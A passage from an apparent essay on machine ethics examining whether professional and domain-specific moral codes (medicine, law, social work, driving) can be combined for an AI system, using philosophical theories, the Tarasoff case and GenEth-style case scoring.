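A hospital uses all these standards. The emergency department treats the most urgent cases first, the personnel office appoints the best-qualified nurse, and the café serves whoever pays. A machine that used one standard throughout might auction places in the queue for surgery, or give the nursing job to the applicant who most needed the money. Walzer's theory also explains the assistant's two rules about illness without referring to harm. Being ill is a reason to receive care, but it usually has no bearing on whether somebody merits a job.

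A defender of common morality can point out that these standards all specify one norm, which is to treat people alike unless they differ in a relevant way. Illness is a relevant difference in an emergency department, and skill is one in recruitment. But the norm does not determine which differences are relevant. That depends on what medical care or a nursing job is for, which one has to learn from the domain. Gert's charge therefore seems right about justice, since the shared principle is close to being a heading and the domain supplies nearly all the content.

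Walzer's theory runs into difficulty because people may disagree about what a good means, as Americans have for decades about how far medical care is something to buy. They may also agree on something unjust. If everyone in a caste society believed that the best work belonged to one caste by birth, Walzer would have trouble explaining what was wrong with it, whereas somebody who believes in a common morality could object at once. New technology makes the problem worse because, as Zuber and colleagues observe, it creates fields of activity that have no settled practices yet and changes existing ones, as dating apps changed what people expect of each other. A machine in a new field has no established meaning to rely on.

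Even Walzer needs one general rule, because the ban on turning success in one sphere into advantages in another cannot belong to any single sphere. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, applies a related idea to how information moves between settings.

### Whether medicine has its own morality

The philosopher Rosamond Rhodes goes further than Walzer, who was mainly concerned with distribution. She argues that medical ethics as a whole differs from common morality and is inconsistent with it. In *Medical Ethics*, a handout for a talk, Rhodes (2020) lists some of the differences. Most people may look after their own interests, make choices however they like, and pass on what they know about others. Doctors must act for the good of patients and society, use scientific evidence, and keep what they know about patients confidential. She adds that doctors must ask questions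 that would be rude at a party, and that they may not have sex with a patient even if the patient consents.

The same moral standards can lead to different judgments about similar acts when the circumstances differ. In *A Defence of medical ethics as uncommon morality*, Rhodes argues that if the standards of common morality lead to one judgment about a kind of conduct, they cannot also lead to the opposite judgment about it. But "Keep your promises" obliges a man who promised to go to a party to go, and obliges his wife, who promised to stay with the children, to stay at home. Their conduct is of the same kind only if one ignores the promises. Similarly, somebody who reads a newspaper in a café does nothing wrong, but a nurse who reads one in a crowded emergency room does, because she has accepted the job and patients are relying on her.

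*Common morality and medical ethics* argues that common morality accounts for all seven of Rhodes's differences. *Doctors should be morally common*, another reply, argues that each of her examples shows the opposite of what she claims. Common morality seems able to explain even the ban on sex with patients, which looks like the hardest case because consent normally settles the matter between adults. A patient depends on the doctor and may not feel free to refuse. Many people object to a university teacher sleeping with an adult student for the same reason, so the explanation does not seem specifically medical.

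Rhodes has a better argument. Beauchamp and Childress say that professional commitments turn some moral ideals into duties, but she objects that they do not explain what these commitments are or how they have this effect. A promise might turn something optional into a duty, but she does not see how it could reverse what a person ought to do, as when a doctor overrides a patient's refusal. Suppose a patient with a ruptured appendix refuses surgery because he is afraid of aliens. It is plausible that his refusal isn't autonomous, so overriding it does not violate his autonomy, but this does not explain why a doctor may make that judgment and a stranger may not.

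She attributes this to the dangerous powers that society gives only to doctors, such as cutting people open and treating some of them against their will. People would be foolish to allow this unless they could trust doctors, so the first duty of medical ethics is to seek trust and deserve it. She adds fifteen other duties, including confidentiality, competence and assessing whether patients can decide for themselves.

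This is a persuasive account of medical ethics, but it may prove less than Rhodes wants. Patients have to trust doctors who have power over them, but clients also have to trust lawyers, and people who confide in a machine have to trust whoever runs it. "Deserve the trust that your powers require" looks like a general norm, and her sixteen duties seem to specify it for medicine. Rhodes would probably disagree, since *Hobbesian Medical Ethics* suggests that every profession may have its own moral rules. There she follows John Rawls, who thought that the parts of society have different principles because they have different purposes and roles.

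Childress and Beauchamp (2021) reply in *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics* that Rhodes has misunderstood them. She attributes to them the view that a particular morality is merely an extrapolation from common morality, but they object that this view does not appear on the page she cites. Both sides accept that doctors have duties that other people lack, but they disagree about whether those duties must be justified by a morality outside medicine. *Doctors should be morally common* argues that a separate medical ethics would be dangerous because it would cut doctors' decisions off from the patients whom medicine exists to serve. The same danger would apply to a medical machine, because if only doctors could say what ethical medicine is, patients would have no moral grounds of their own for objecting to how the machine treated them.

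### What a role can permit

Most of Rhodes's examples give doctors stricter duties than other people have. Lawyers often claim permission to do what would otherwise be wrong, which is more troubling. Suppose a defence lawyer knows that a witness is telling the truth and cross-examines her so that the jury will think she is lying. In ordinary life this would be a cruel deception. According to Kruse, the moral philosophers who founded legal ethics as an academic field in the 1970s explained such conduct by a "role-morality" that competed with ordinary duties. They accepted that a good lawyer must pursue the client's interests to the arguable limits of the law, even when this harms other people.

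The usual defence of lawyers who argue for only one side is that a court is more likely to reach the right verdict, and less likely to convict innocent people, when each side has such a lawyer. A lawyer who held back whenever she thought her client was guilty would be taking over the jury's job.

In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), Arthur Applbaum argues that a professional role cannot ordinarily give someone permission to wrong people. He considers Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who worked for the king and then for the Revolution, which had him behead the king. Sanson could say that he was a professional, that judging the condemned was somebody else's job, and that he did his own job well. Applbaum doubts that any of this could make the killings right if they were otherwise wrong. Giving an act a professional name does not change what else it is. An execution is still a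 killing, and a cross-examination described as a test of the evidence can still be an attempt to mislead the jury.

The lawyer can still defend herself by appealing to what everybody, including the witness, gains from fair trials. But that argument rests on common morality, and her role is one of the facts to which it applies. Kruse also reports that more recent legal scholarship rejects the premise that lawyers owe their clients such extreme partisanship. Scholars who still disagree tend to appeal to values from outside the profession. Simon, who wrote *The Practice of Justice* (1998), makes justice the central standard for lawyers, and he describes Wendel and some other recent theorists as subordinating justice to the needs of social order.

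Applbaum's challenge is especially hard to answer when the role belongs to a machine. The roles of lawyer and doctor developed over centuries, and outsiders had some chance to object. A company can give a program a new role by writing a paragraph of instructions. If roles created permissions, the company could make it acceptable for the program to mislead customers just by calling it a negotiator.

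### Features that change direction

In *Ethics without Principles* (2004), his fullest statement of moral particularism, Jonathan Dancy rejects an assumption behind the explanations so far, that a morally relevant feature such as deception counts the same way throughout a domain. He holds that a feature can count for an action in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third. For example, having borrowed a book from somebody is normally a reason to return it to him, but if he stole it from a library, Dancy thinks there is no reason to return it to him. Ross would say instead that the duty to return it to him still exists but a stronger duty outweighs it.

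The difference affects how one builds a machine. Jeremy, the program that adds up pleasure, would count a bully's enjoyment in favour of bullying, whereas most people think the enjoyment makes it worse. GenEth has a similar limitation because its principles consist only of lower bounds. An action that satisfies one duty better, and the others equally well, can never become less preferable as a result, so no principle of this form can represent a feature that counts for some actions and against others. An ethicist can avoid this problem by splitting the feature in two, for example into innocent pleasure and cruel pleasure. If Dancy is right, however, the ethicist may have to keep splitting features indefinitely.

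*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) gives an example of how interactions can make a choice harder to compute. A customer at a salad bar rates each ingredient from −10 to +10. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple both score above 9, but together they score −10. If the ingredients did not affect one another, he could take everything he liked. If any combination may have a surprising taste, finding the best salad from 30 ingredients means considering 2³⁰ − 1 combinations, which is over a billion and would take about 34 years at one per second. Stenseke uses the example to introduce the amount of computation a problem can require, not to defend Dancy. But if moral features interacted this freely, a machine could not learn what to do from any manageable number of cases.

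There is some evidence that ethical rules stay the same from case to case within one narrow dilemma. MedEthEx learned from four cases to give the accepted answer in all 18, which would be surprising if harm, benefit and autonomy switched unpredictably between counting for and against an action. All 18 cases concerned patients refusing treatment, so the result is little evidence about whether the rules differ between domains.

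Dancy's view seems most plausible when we compare different domains. Deceiving a patient about his diagnosis is normally wrong because it is deception. But bluffing is part of poker, and it would be odd to say that each bluff is slightly wrong but outweighed by the fun. So the ethics of two domains might both mention deception but give it different weights, or even count it against an action in one domain and in favor of an action in the other.

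The usual reply is that some reasons count for or against an action by default. Deception counts against an action unless something about the situation stops it from counting, so we need to explain why bluffing is acceptable at poker but not why lying to a patient is bad. Dancy accepts that there are default reasons, though he does not think they amount to principles. Margaret Little and Mark Lance, who have criticised Dancy, give such generalisations a larger role in moral understanding. In their view, people understand exceptions by knowing how they differ from the standard case.

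*Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* argues that if no set of principles can fully capture morality, that is a serious problem for theories that reduce right and wrong to one thing, such as the amount of pleasure. The paper adds that pluralist theories whose principles allow exceptions, like that of Beauchamp and Childress, do not obviously fail for the same reason.

A machine with default reasons would also need to identify the conditions that cancel or weaken them. Some of these conditions seem to be the same in very different domains, which makes the defaults more useful than they would be if every domain had its own exceptions. Poker players have agreed to be bluffed, boxers to be hit, and surgical patients to be cut, and in each case consent removes or greatly weakens an objection that would otherwise be decisive. Consent does not have this effect everywhere.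 It does not lift the ban on sex with patients, because patients are dependent, but dependence is also accepted as a reason in other domains.

### What follows for combining domain ethics

If Beauchamp and Childress are right, the ethics of different domains can in principle be combined by tracing each domain rule back to a general norm and the facts that led from the norm to the rule. The machine could then use these norms in a domain that has no rules, but it would have to specify them for that domain itself, and nobody has a reliable way to tell a good specification from a convenient one. If Gert is right, the combined ethics would consist of ten rules and a procedure for exceptions, with each profession's duties still listed separately.

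If Walzer or Rhodes is right, only a small part of the ethics of different domains can be combined. That part might include the rule against turning success in one sphere into advantages in another, and perhaps a minimal morality that all societies share, which Walzer defended in later work. The machine would have to keep the remaining rules separate for each domain and identify which domain it was in.

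If Dancy is right, the ethics of different domains cannot be combined as a set of principles. A machine might still learn to act well in many domains from many cases, since he thinks good people manage without principles. Such a machine would be hard to check, however, because there would be no principles to inspect. Default reasons would restore some principles, but only as starting points.

Annoni proposes a compromise where common morality provides the framework and each profession adds its own duties. This seems closest to what the arguments support. Common morality can explain most of Rhodes's examples and limit what roles permit, but it gives little guidance on who should get what until the domain's purpose is known.

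Running GenEth's check for contradictions on cases pooled from two domains would help to show how far the compromise works. If a few features with the same meaning in both domains, such as consent and dependence, could explain why similar cases got opposite verdicts, that would favour common morality. If only adding the domain's name as a feature resolved the contradictions, that would favour Walzer and Rhodes. If every feature the ethicist added led to new contradictions, Dancy would have the best explanation.

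## Testing whether two domains' rules are compatible

Pooling cases from two domains can reveal a conflict only if it is clear what counts as one. Two rules conflict when both apply to one agent in one situation and the agent cannot obey both. Many rules that sound opposed do not conflict, because an agent can follow both.

Suppose two rules both cover a situation *s*, and let *A*₁(*s*) and *A*₂(*s*) be the sets of available actions that comply with the first and second rule, respectively. The rules conflict in *s* if these sets have no action in common, and they are compatible if they conflict in no situation. A conflict depends on the agent's options as well as on the rules, so it may disappear when another option becomes available.

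### Differences that are not conflicts

A hospital's emergency department and its personnel office follow different rules about whom to prioritize, but the rules govern different decisions, so following one doesn't break the other.

A rule that permits an act is compatible with a rule that requires it. Suppose one code requires doctors to tell a patient's family about a contagious disease and another permits it. A doctor who tells the family complies with both, because a permission rules nothing out. If one code permitted telling them and the other forbade it, she could still comply with both by keeping quiet, but she would give up a choice that one of them leaves to her. Logicians would call those two codes inconsistent, because one implies that she may tell the family and the other that she may not.

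Two obligations can also contradict each other without ever applying together. The hospital assistant's two rules about illness never apply together as long as it doesn't advise and screen the same person at once. Contradictory obligations make compliance impossible only when their scopes overlap, as when an applicant asks for health advice during her screening. Professional codes often leave their scope vague, probably because their authors assume that each reader has only one profession.

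### Disclosing a client's secrets to prevent harm

Professional confidentiality rules show how hard it can be to tell whether two obligations really conflict. According to a lawsuit by Tatiana Tarasoff's parents, Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He did not name Tarasoff, but it was easy to work out that he meant her. The psychologist had the campus police detain him, but they released him because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior then stopped further attempts to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October.

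In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (Tobriner, 1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that Tatiana Tarasoff's parents could sue the therapists of the man who killed her for failing to protect her. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient is a serious danger to someone else must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or calling the police. The therapist must keep the patient's secrets unless disclosure is necessary to prevent the danger, and even then should be discreet.

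Secrecy and protection would conflict in such a case if both duties were absolute. The court made them compatible by ending the duty of secrecy where protecting someone requires disclosure. The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right, and the therapists added that patients say less if they cannot rely on secrecy. Tobriner accepted that therapists would give some unnecessary warnings, but he thought the lives that other warnings might save justified this.

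American lawyers have more freedom to stay silent. The American Bar Association's model *Rule 1.6*, which states adapt for their own lawyers, forbids a lawyer to reveal information about a client's case without the client's consent. Among other exceptions, it allows the lawyer to reveal what is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. In *Elijah W. v. Superior Court*, Perluss (2013) wrote that California lawyers had a similar permission, but only where the harm would come from a criminal act. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) requires lawyers to reveal this information.

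Suppose a man tells a machine that acts as both his therapist and his legal adviser that he will shoot his former business partner tomorrow, and the machine has good reason to believe him. The machine must protect the partner as a therapist, and the ABA's rule for lawyers permits it to reveal the threat. Warning the partner complies with both rules, so the most obvious difference between the two professions is not a conflict. But the client loses some confidentiality, because a human lawyer might have kept his secret.

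Weaker evidence is more of a problem. The therapist's duty begins when there is a serious danger of violence, but the lawyer's permission begins only when death or serious injury is reasonably certain. If the threat falls between these two thresholds, the machine must protect the partner but must not reveal what the man told it. It may be able to do both, for example by persuading him to go into hospital, but not if only a warning would work. Since predictions of violence are so unreliable, many real threats probably fall into this range.

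A psychotherapist can be in the same position when a defence lawyer hires her as an expert. Johnson (2016) explains that in *Elijah W.* a California appeal court made a narrow exception for this situation, under which the lawyer's privilege outweighs both the *Tarasoff* duty and the therapist's duty to report child abuse.

The ABA's rule also lets lawyers disclose what other laws require them to disclose, so their duty of secrecy would seem to give way whenever another profession's law required disclosure. But this exception may not help somebody who works for a lawyer without being one.

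### A social worker in a law office

*Social Workers in North Carolina Public Defender Offices* (Spiegel, 2025) describes how public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, increasingly employ social workers. The social workers find clients housing or treatment and look for anything in clients' lives that might justify a lighter sentence. One recalls arriving at a trailer and finding the front door wide open and a baby in a car seat on the sofa. The social worker called out several times and was about to leave and call the police when the client's sister came out of the back.

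Social workers generally have to report suspected child abuse, whereas lawyers generally may not report it if they learn of it while representing a client. The D.C. Bar's *Ethics Opinion 282*, from 1998, considers a social worker who has both duties because she works for a lawyer. D.C. law required her to report at once if she had reasonable cause to suspect abuse or neglect, but she also had to keep the client's secrets. The lawyers' rules made an exception for disclosures "required by law", but the D.C. Bar concluded that this did not cover a law that applied only to the social worker, so she could not fulfill both duties.

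The D.C. Bar called this a "quandary". It is worse for the social worker than for the lawyer, who must take reasonable care to prevent leaks but need not stop a report that the law requires. The lawyer must warn the client about the problem before involving a social worker in the case, and must not ask the social worker to ignore the law. Neither requirement lets the social worker comply with both duties once she has learned of the abuse.

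Each rule makes sense by itself. Young children can rarely report abuse themselves, and people accused of crimes will not speak freely to lawyers who might report them. The problem arises only when one person has both jobs, so someone could study either rule alone without noticing it.

American authorities have resolved the conflict in opposite ways. Spiegel reports that a Kentucky statute puts the lawyer's privilege first for social workers in public defender offices, whatever their licences require. Nevada's ethics committee likewise thought the lawyer should decide, at least for social work students, whom it treated as legal assistants. The National Association for Public Defense's *Formal Ethics Opinion 14-1* (2023) forbids social workers to report abuse without the express permission of the lawyer they work for. But Louisiana's Attorney General concluded that they must still report abuse,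 and public defenders in Connecticut warn their clients that the team's social worker will have to report it.

Other solutions narrow the scope of a duty instead of ranking one duty above the other. Maryland's Attorney General thought that a therapist to whom a lawyer refers a client must report what she learns before a criminal case begins, but that the lawyer decides once the case is pending. The D.C. Code now exempts people who work under a lawyer from reporting in some circumstances, which removes much of the conflict. According to a Maine Legislature document, the same conflict exists there and will remain until the statute or the lawyers' rules change.

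These authorities would probably have agreed more if the two professions' rules had contained the answer. A machine that had learned both sets of rules perfectly would still need somebody to specify which duty comes first, and the answer would depend on the state and perhaps on the date of the charge.

Someone who only reads the two sets of rules side by side can also miss a conflict that depends on how lawyers apply them. North Carolina requires everyone, including lawyers, to report child abuse, with narrow exceptions, so the statute seems to give lawyers and social workers the same duty. Yet the State Bar lets a lawyer decide in good faith not to report if reporting would substantially damage the client's interests, though the lawyer could still be prosecuted. Spiegel therefore thinks that the tension between the two professions may persist in such a state, and may even be worse.

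### A driver and a patient with the same scores

The quandary arises when one person has two jobs, but a program that learns from cases can encounter a contradiction even when no one holds both jobs. GenEth checks for contradictions, and it would report one if cases from two domains had identical scores but opposite verdicts.

In the sixth of Anderson and Anderson's driving cases, a person is in front of the car and the driver cannot change lanes. He will soon be unable to stop in time, and he has not begun to brake. The ethicist wants the car to take control. The medical case in the table below was constructed for comparison and is not from the Andersons' work. A competent patient refuses an operation, knowing that he will suffer serious harm without it, and the doctor could operate anyway. The table lists the scores for autonomy and for preventing harm, in that order, on the driving case's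 scale of −1 to +1.

| Case | Override | Do not override | Better action | Override minus do not override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver about to hit a person | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | Override | −2, +2 |
| Competent patient refusing an operation | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | Do not override | −2, +2 |

The cases have identical duty differentials but opposite verdicts. A better learning method would not help, because any principle that depends only on these two numbers must give the same verdict in both cases.

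The obvious difference between them is that the driver is about to hit somebody else, whereas the patient endangers only himself. An ethicist could therefore add a duty to protect third parties. Overriding the driver does 2 points better on this duty than leaving him in control, while for the patient the differential is 0. This principle then fits both verdicts:

Δthird parties ≥ 1 or (Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δthird parties ≥ −1).

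Roughly, the machine should protect third parties and otherwise let people make their own choices. The new duty also applies outside driving. Tobriner cites earlier cases in which courts held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease.

The Andersons' fourth driving case poses a problem for this repair. A driver, alone in his car, has a bale of hay ahead and cannot change lanes. He starts to brake, but another vehicle is so close behind that it will hit him if he brakes suddenly. The ethicist again wants the car to take control. The differential for preventing harm is 4, twice as large as when the car is about to hit a person. Some of the harm may be to people in the vehicle behind, but much of it would presumably be to the driver himself.

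GenEth could still fit this case, because taking control also scores 1 point higher on preventing collisions, which the Andersons explain as damage to vehicles. But that would be a bad explanation of why the two cases differ, because the machine would overrule a driver to prevent damage to his vehicle and refuse to overrule a patient to save his life.

A better explanation is that the lone driver has not chosen to be hit. He may not know how close the other vehicle is, just as the driver in the sixth case may not have seen the person in front of him. The patient, however, knows what will happen and has made up his mind. John Stuart Mill drew a similar distinction in *On Liberty*. He allowed a bystander to seize someone about to cross an unsafe bridge without knowing the danger, since that person does not want to fall into the river.

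MedEthEx already had a finer scale for this, with +2 for accepting a fully autonomous refusal and +1 for accepting any other. If the patient's refusal gets +2, the autonomy differential for operating on him becomes −3, while the differential for overriding either driver stays at −2. The following principle fits all three cases without any duty to third parties:

Δautonomy ≥ 3 or (Δpreventing harm ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ −2).

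These are two of the four conditions that MedEthEx learned only from cases about patients. So a medical principle would give the right verdict on both drivers if an inattentive driver's choice is about as autonomous as a confused or misinformed patient's.

The finer scale is not enough by itself, however. A driver who deliberately aims at a pedestrian has made a fully autonomous choice, so overriding him scores −3 for autonomy and +2 for preventing harm, exactly as for the patient. The car should obviously stop him. With both repairs, a principle can handle all four people. One action is preferable to another if its differentials meet any of these conditions:

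- third parties is at least +1;
- preventing harm is at least +1 and autonomy at least −2;
- autonomy is at least +3 and third parties at least −1.

Under this principle, a machine may overrule people to protect somebody else, or to protect them from a danger they don't fully understand. The machine respects a fully autonomous choice that endangers nobody else. The principle gives some guidance even in a domain that contributed no cases. For example, if a man refused to leave a flooding house, a rescue robot would have to find out whether he knew how high the water would rise and whether children were upstairs.

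Further cases would probably require more changes. A driver who understands the risks and refuses to wear a seat belt mostly endangers himself, yet many countries require him to wear one. Perhaps the relevant difference is that a seat belt is a minor imposition, whereas an operation invades the body. That difference could also explain the original pair of cases, without reference to third parties or to what the driver had noticed. To decide between these explanations, the ethicist would need cases where they lead to different verdicts, such as a car that could stop an inattentive driver only by injuring him.

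An ethicist could avoid all this work by labelling each case with its domain and using the label to choose between two principles, one for driving that puts preventing harm first and one for medicine that puts autonomy first. The label would have to be separate from the principles because GenEth cannot use it as a feature. Both actions in a case belong to the same domain, so the differential for the label is always 0.

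Both original verdicts would then be correct, but the rescue robot would have no principle to use in the flooded house. A verdict from driving also could not count against one from medicine, so it would never give doctors a reason to reconsider theirs. Unlike the label, the duty to third parties and the finer measure of autonomy consolidate the two domains, because they apply in both and explain why the verdicts differ.

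### Scores without a common scale

The contradiction between the driver and the patient also depends on how people assign the numbers. Suppose the driving ethicist had used smaller units, so that every driving score doubled while the medical scores stayed the same. Overriding the driver would then have differentials of −4 and +4, against −2 and +2 for the patient. A principle over the original two duties would now fit both verdicts:

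Δpreventing harm ≥ 3 or (Δautonomy ≥ 1 and Δpreventing harm ≥ −3).

The contradiction has disappeared, although neither case has changed. Doubling the driving scores in a pooled set of cases amounts to claiming that more is at stake on the road than in the hospital, and nobody has argued for that. A poor match between scales could also produce a contradiction where the ethicists do not disagree.

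Even within driving, the scale seems inconsistent. Taking control has a harm differential of 2 when the car is about to hit a pedestrian and 4 when another vehicle is about to hit the lone driver's car. Most people would expect the pedestrian to be hurt more than the driver.

Harm may fit on a common scale, because a broken leg is about as bad whether a car or a surgeon causes it. Autonomy is harder to compare, because neither domain's cases show how losing control of a steering wheel for two seconds compares with an unwanted operation. Somebody would have to ask ethicists about cases that belong to both domains, such as a patient who insists on driving himself home while still drowsy from an anaesthetic.

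The two domains' features may not match either. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, found that the ethical features in existing systems "vary wildly". The Andersons' care robot, for example, has a duty to stay ready for work, which mostly concerns its battery, and a far more abstract duty to do good. A system for unmanned aircraft treats not hitting people and not hitting other aircraft as separate features, although both concern safety. Dennis and Fisher add that researchers do not yet understand what makes a feature suitable. If two domains use different names for the same harm, a check on their pooled cases could miss a contradiction.

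Ranking principles instead of scoring them would avoid the need for a common scale. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, propose giving a machine a ranked list of moral principles, with ties allowed. They imagine a hospital robot that has enough charge to resuscitate a patient but not to then get back to its charging station. If other emergencies are likely later, a robot that maximises expected benefit might leave the patient and go to recharge. They want explicit principles to rule this out.

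But rankings can conflict too. If the rules for medicine rank autonomy above preventing harm and the rules for driving rank them the other way round, no single ranking preserves both. A strict ranking that puts autonomy first also means that preventing a great harm can't justify even a slight interference with autonomy.

### Conflicts that no pair reveals

GenEth compares two actions at a time, but Anderson and Anderson want a machine to use its principle to sort a whole list of actions. This works only if the preferences do not form a cycle. The principle with the finer measure of autonomy can produce such a cycle. Suppose the doctor has a third option, which is to have the patient's family pressure the patient until he gives in.

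| Action | Autonomy | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 |
| Have the family press him | 0 | 0 |
| Operate anyway | −1 | +1 |

Pressing him is preferable to accepting his refusal, because it scores 1 point higher on preventing harm and only 2 points lower on autonomy. Operating is preferable to pressing him, because it scores 1 point higher on preventing harm and 1 point lower on autonomy. Yet accepting his refusal is preferable to operating, because it scores 3 points higher on autonomy. Each pair has a clear answer, but no action is best, and an ethicist who entered these comparisons one at a time might never notice the cycle.

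Rules stated in words can have the same problem. Suppose a public defender's social worker has three duties: to visit the client's home and learn about his family, to report any child abuse she discovers, and to keep what she learns secret. Suppose also that someone in the home is neglecting a child. When she takes the case, she can plan to fulfil any two of these duties, but not all three. If she doesn't visit, she discovers nothing to report or keep secret. If she does visit, she can report what she finds or keep it secret, but not both.

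Some offices therefore "wall off" their social workers, keeping them away from clients and giving them only the information they need to recommend services. Spiegel points out that this avoids the conflict but prevents the social worker from being a full member of the team. The office also loses the social worker's visits to clients, which are often the best way to learn about a client's life.

Checking every group of rules for compatibility is hardly possible, since even twenty rules form more than a million groups of two or more. For a machine with rules from many domains, it would probably be more practical to search for situations where the machine has no acceptable action, then work out which rules are responsible.

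## Using several domain ethics without merging them

The rules for therapists conflict with the rules for defence lawyers, yet both professions function reasonably well because few people practise both at once. A machine with many sets of rules could avoid most conflicts in the same way, by following one set at a time. Each set would only have to work in its own domain, even if it were incompatible with the others, but the machine would have to know which domain it was in.

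### Machines that stay in one domain

A machine is most certain to know which domain it is in if it works in only one. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview, Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos ask the Andersons whether a finite set of principles could pick out what matters morally in every situation. They call this the "Moral Frame Problem", after an old puzzle about how a program can tell which facts are relevant to its task. Susan Anderson replies that machines will probably work in particular domains for the foreseeable future, and that each will need only a few ethically relevant features and a principle learned from the dilemmas it is likely to meet. Inquirer's *The promise of ethical machines* illustrates how much these features can differ between domains. A search-and-rescue robot has to consider how many victims are in an area and how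 likely they are to survive, whereas a robot that looks after one elderly person has to respect her autonomy and never has to choose between victims.

Susan Anderson adds that a machine never has to work out whether a situation is ethically significant. In any situation, some of its possible actions are better than others, so it can rank all of them by its principle, however trivial they are. This is a good answer for a machine with one principle, but a machine with several still has to decide which one to rank its actions by. It therefore still faces the frame problem, now as the problem of recognising the domain.

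In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), to which the Andersons contributed, they also recommend keeping a person in the loop where people do not agree about the ethics. Until recently they thought this ruled out letting machines make any life-and-death decisions alone. Susan Anderson now makes an exception for driverless cars. She argues that everybody agrees that causing the least harm is central, and that driverless cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do. The public could have a say in what the cars should do when a death is unavoidable, and the cars could follow the majority's view. She considers this consistent with her old position because people would have made the decisions in advance. But the same reasoning would let a machine act alone on any disputed question that people had voted on beforehand, even if ethicists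 disagreed.

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object to keeping machines out of disputed areas. They argue that deciding not to act has a moral dimension too, as the debate about active and passive euthanasia shows, and that people lose whatever good the machine would have done. The researchers still favour building machines for particular domains. They surveyed 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines and found that almost three in four of the designs were not specific to any domain. A narrower scope makes the work more manageable, because medicine already has its four principles and armies already have the laws of armed conflict. Tolmeijer and colleagues would combine ethical theory with the ethics that experts in a domain accept, and have those experts assemble typical cases with agreed answers for testing the machines. This would be a clear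 improvement, since more than half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one. But they warn that what works in one domain may not transfer to another, so a hospital that had built a good ward robot might have to start again to build a good machine for recruiting staff.

Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, wants one machine to handle different contexts by changing how much credence it gives to each ethical theory, while remaining consistent within each context. Such a machine could put autonomy first in a hospital and safety first on the road, but treating two similar patients differently would be a fault. This is a much weaker requirement than compatibility. Nallur thinks domain-specific ethics might be a step towards ethical machines in general. He also notes that changing contexts make verification difficult. When researchers checked mathematically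 that an unmanned aircraft would choose the least unethical plan, verifying four properties took four days, and the context of a flight can change much faster than that.

All of these proposals predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which brought general-purpose language models into wide use. Tolmeijer and colleagues recommended domain-specific machines partly because artificial general intelligence did not exist, and Susan Anderson expected developers to keep building machines for particular domains. Many developers still do, but millions of people now use a single program both to draft a contract and to ask about a rash. Nallur's proposal fits this use better because it never assumed a separate machine for each job.

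### Agreement on cases without a shared theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) can be used to defend a machine with unrelated rules for each domain against the objection that its ethics is incoherent because no theory explains why it behaves one way in a hospital and another in a courtroom. Sunstein argued that people can often agree on how to settle a particular case while disagreeing about the theory behind it or leaving the theory unstated. For example, people may agree to protect an endangered species even though some think nature has value in itself, some worry about the ecosystem, and others think the species might yield a medicine. Judges who disagree about the foundations of law still have to decide cases together, and they can often do so by arguing about something more specific.

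Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked for the American commission on research with human subjects, also saw that its members usually agreed about particular kinds of research but differed when they explained why. GenEth relies on this too, because the ethicists who enter verdicts don't have to give the same reasons for them, or any reasons.

Sunstein also described the reverse situation, in which people accept an abstract principle without agreeing on what it requires. For example, the people drafting a constitution may all accept "equality". Doctors, lawyers, financial advisers and security officials agree in this way when they all accept "be honest". A machine has to act in particular cases, so a more specific agreement is more useful to it, such as an agreement that doctors should answer a patient who asks what her biopsy found.

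Sunstein accepted that people can agree on something unjust, and that they may need a theory to see the injustice. A machine faces a further problem in new cases, because people who support a rule for different reasons will extend it differently. Suppose two managers agree that the hospital assistant should not ask job applicants about illness. One thinks the question invades their privacy, and the other thinks it leads to unfair rejections. Then someone who has written publicly about her epilepsy applies. The first manager may accept the panel considering what she has published, while the second will object as strongly as before. The rule they agreed on does not settle the matter, because it covers only what the assistant asks.

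### Standards for conversations, roles and communities

Recent versions of the approach are about language models, and they divide up domains differently. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) starts from kinds of speech. People judge "It's raining" by whether it is true, advice by whether it serves a goal the listener has reason to pursue, and a promise by whether the speaker keeps it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that no single standard is likely to work for everything a conversational program says. They then turn to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in a cooperative conversation should give enough information but not too much, say only what they have evidence for, stay relevant and be clear. These maxims seem to apply in every domain to some degree, but what satisfies them varies so much that they are not enough to guide a machine.

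The missing content comes from the purpose of the conversation. In science, where people want to explain, predict and control things, claims should be accurate, consistent and as simple as possible. These aims sometimes compete, as when a simple equation is easier to understand than a complicated one that fits the data better. The standards also vary within science. A journal article needs evidence and citations for nearly every claim, a school textbook may simplify, and two scientists looking for ideas over lunch may rely on hunches. So science may be too broad for a machine to apply one set of rules to all of it.

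In public political debate the main standard is civility, which lets people cooperate despite their disagreements. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would focus on conventions that express respect, tolerance and consideration. They do not want machines to follow every local convention about politeness, because in a caste-based society politeness may require some people to humble themselves before others. Their approach avoids the main difficulty with Walzer's spheres of justice, but it does so by judging local conventions against a more general standard.

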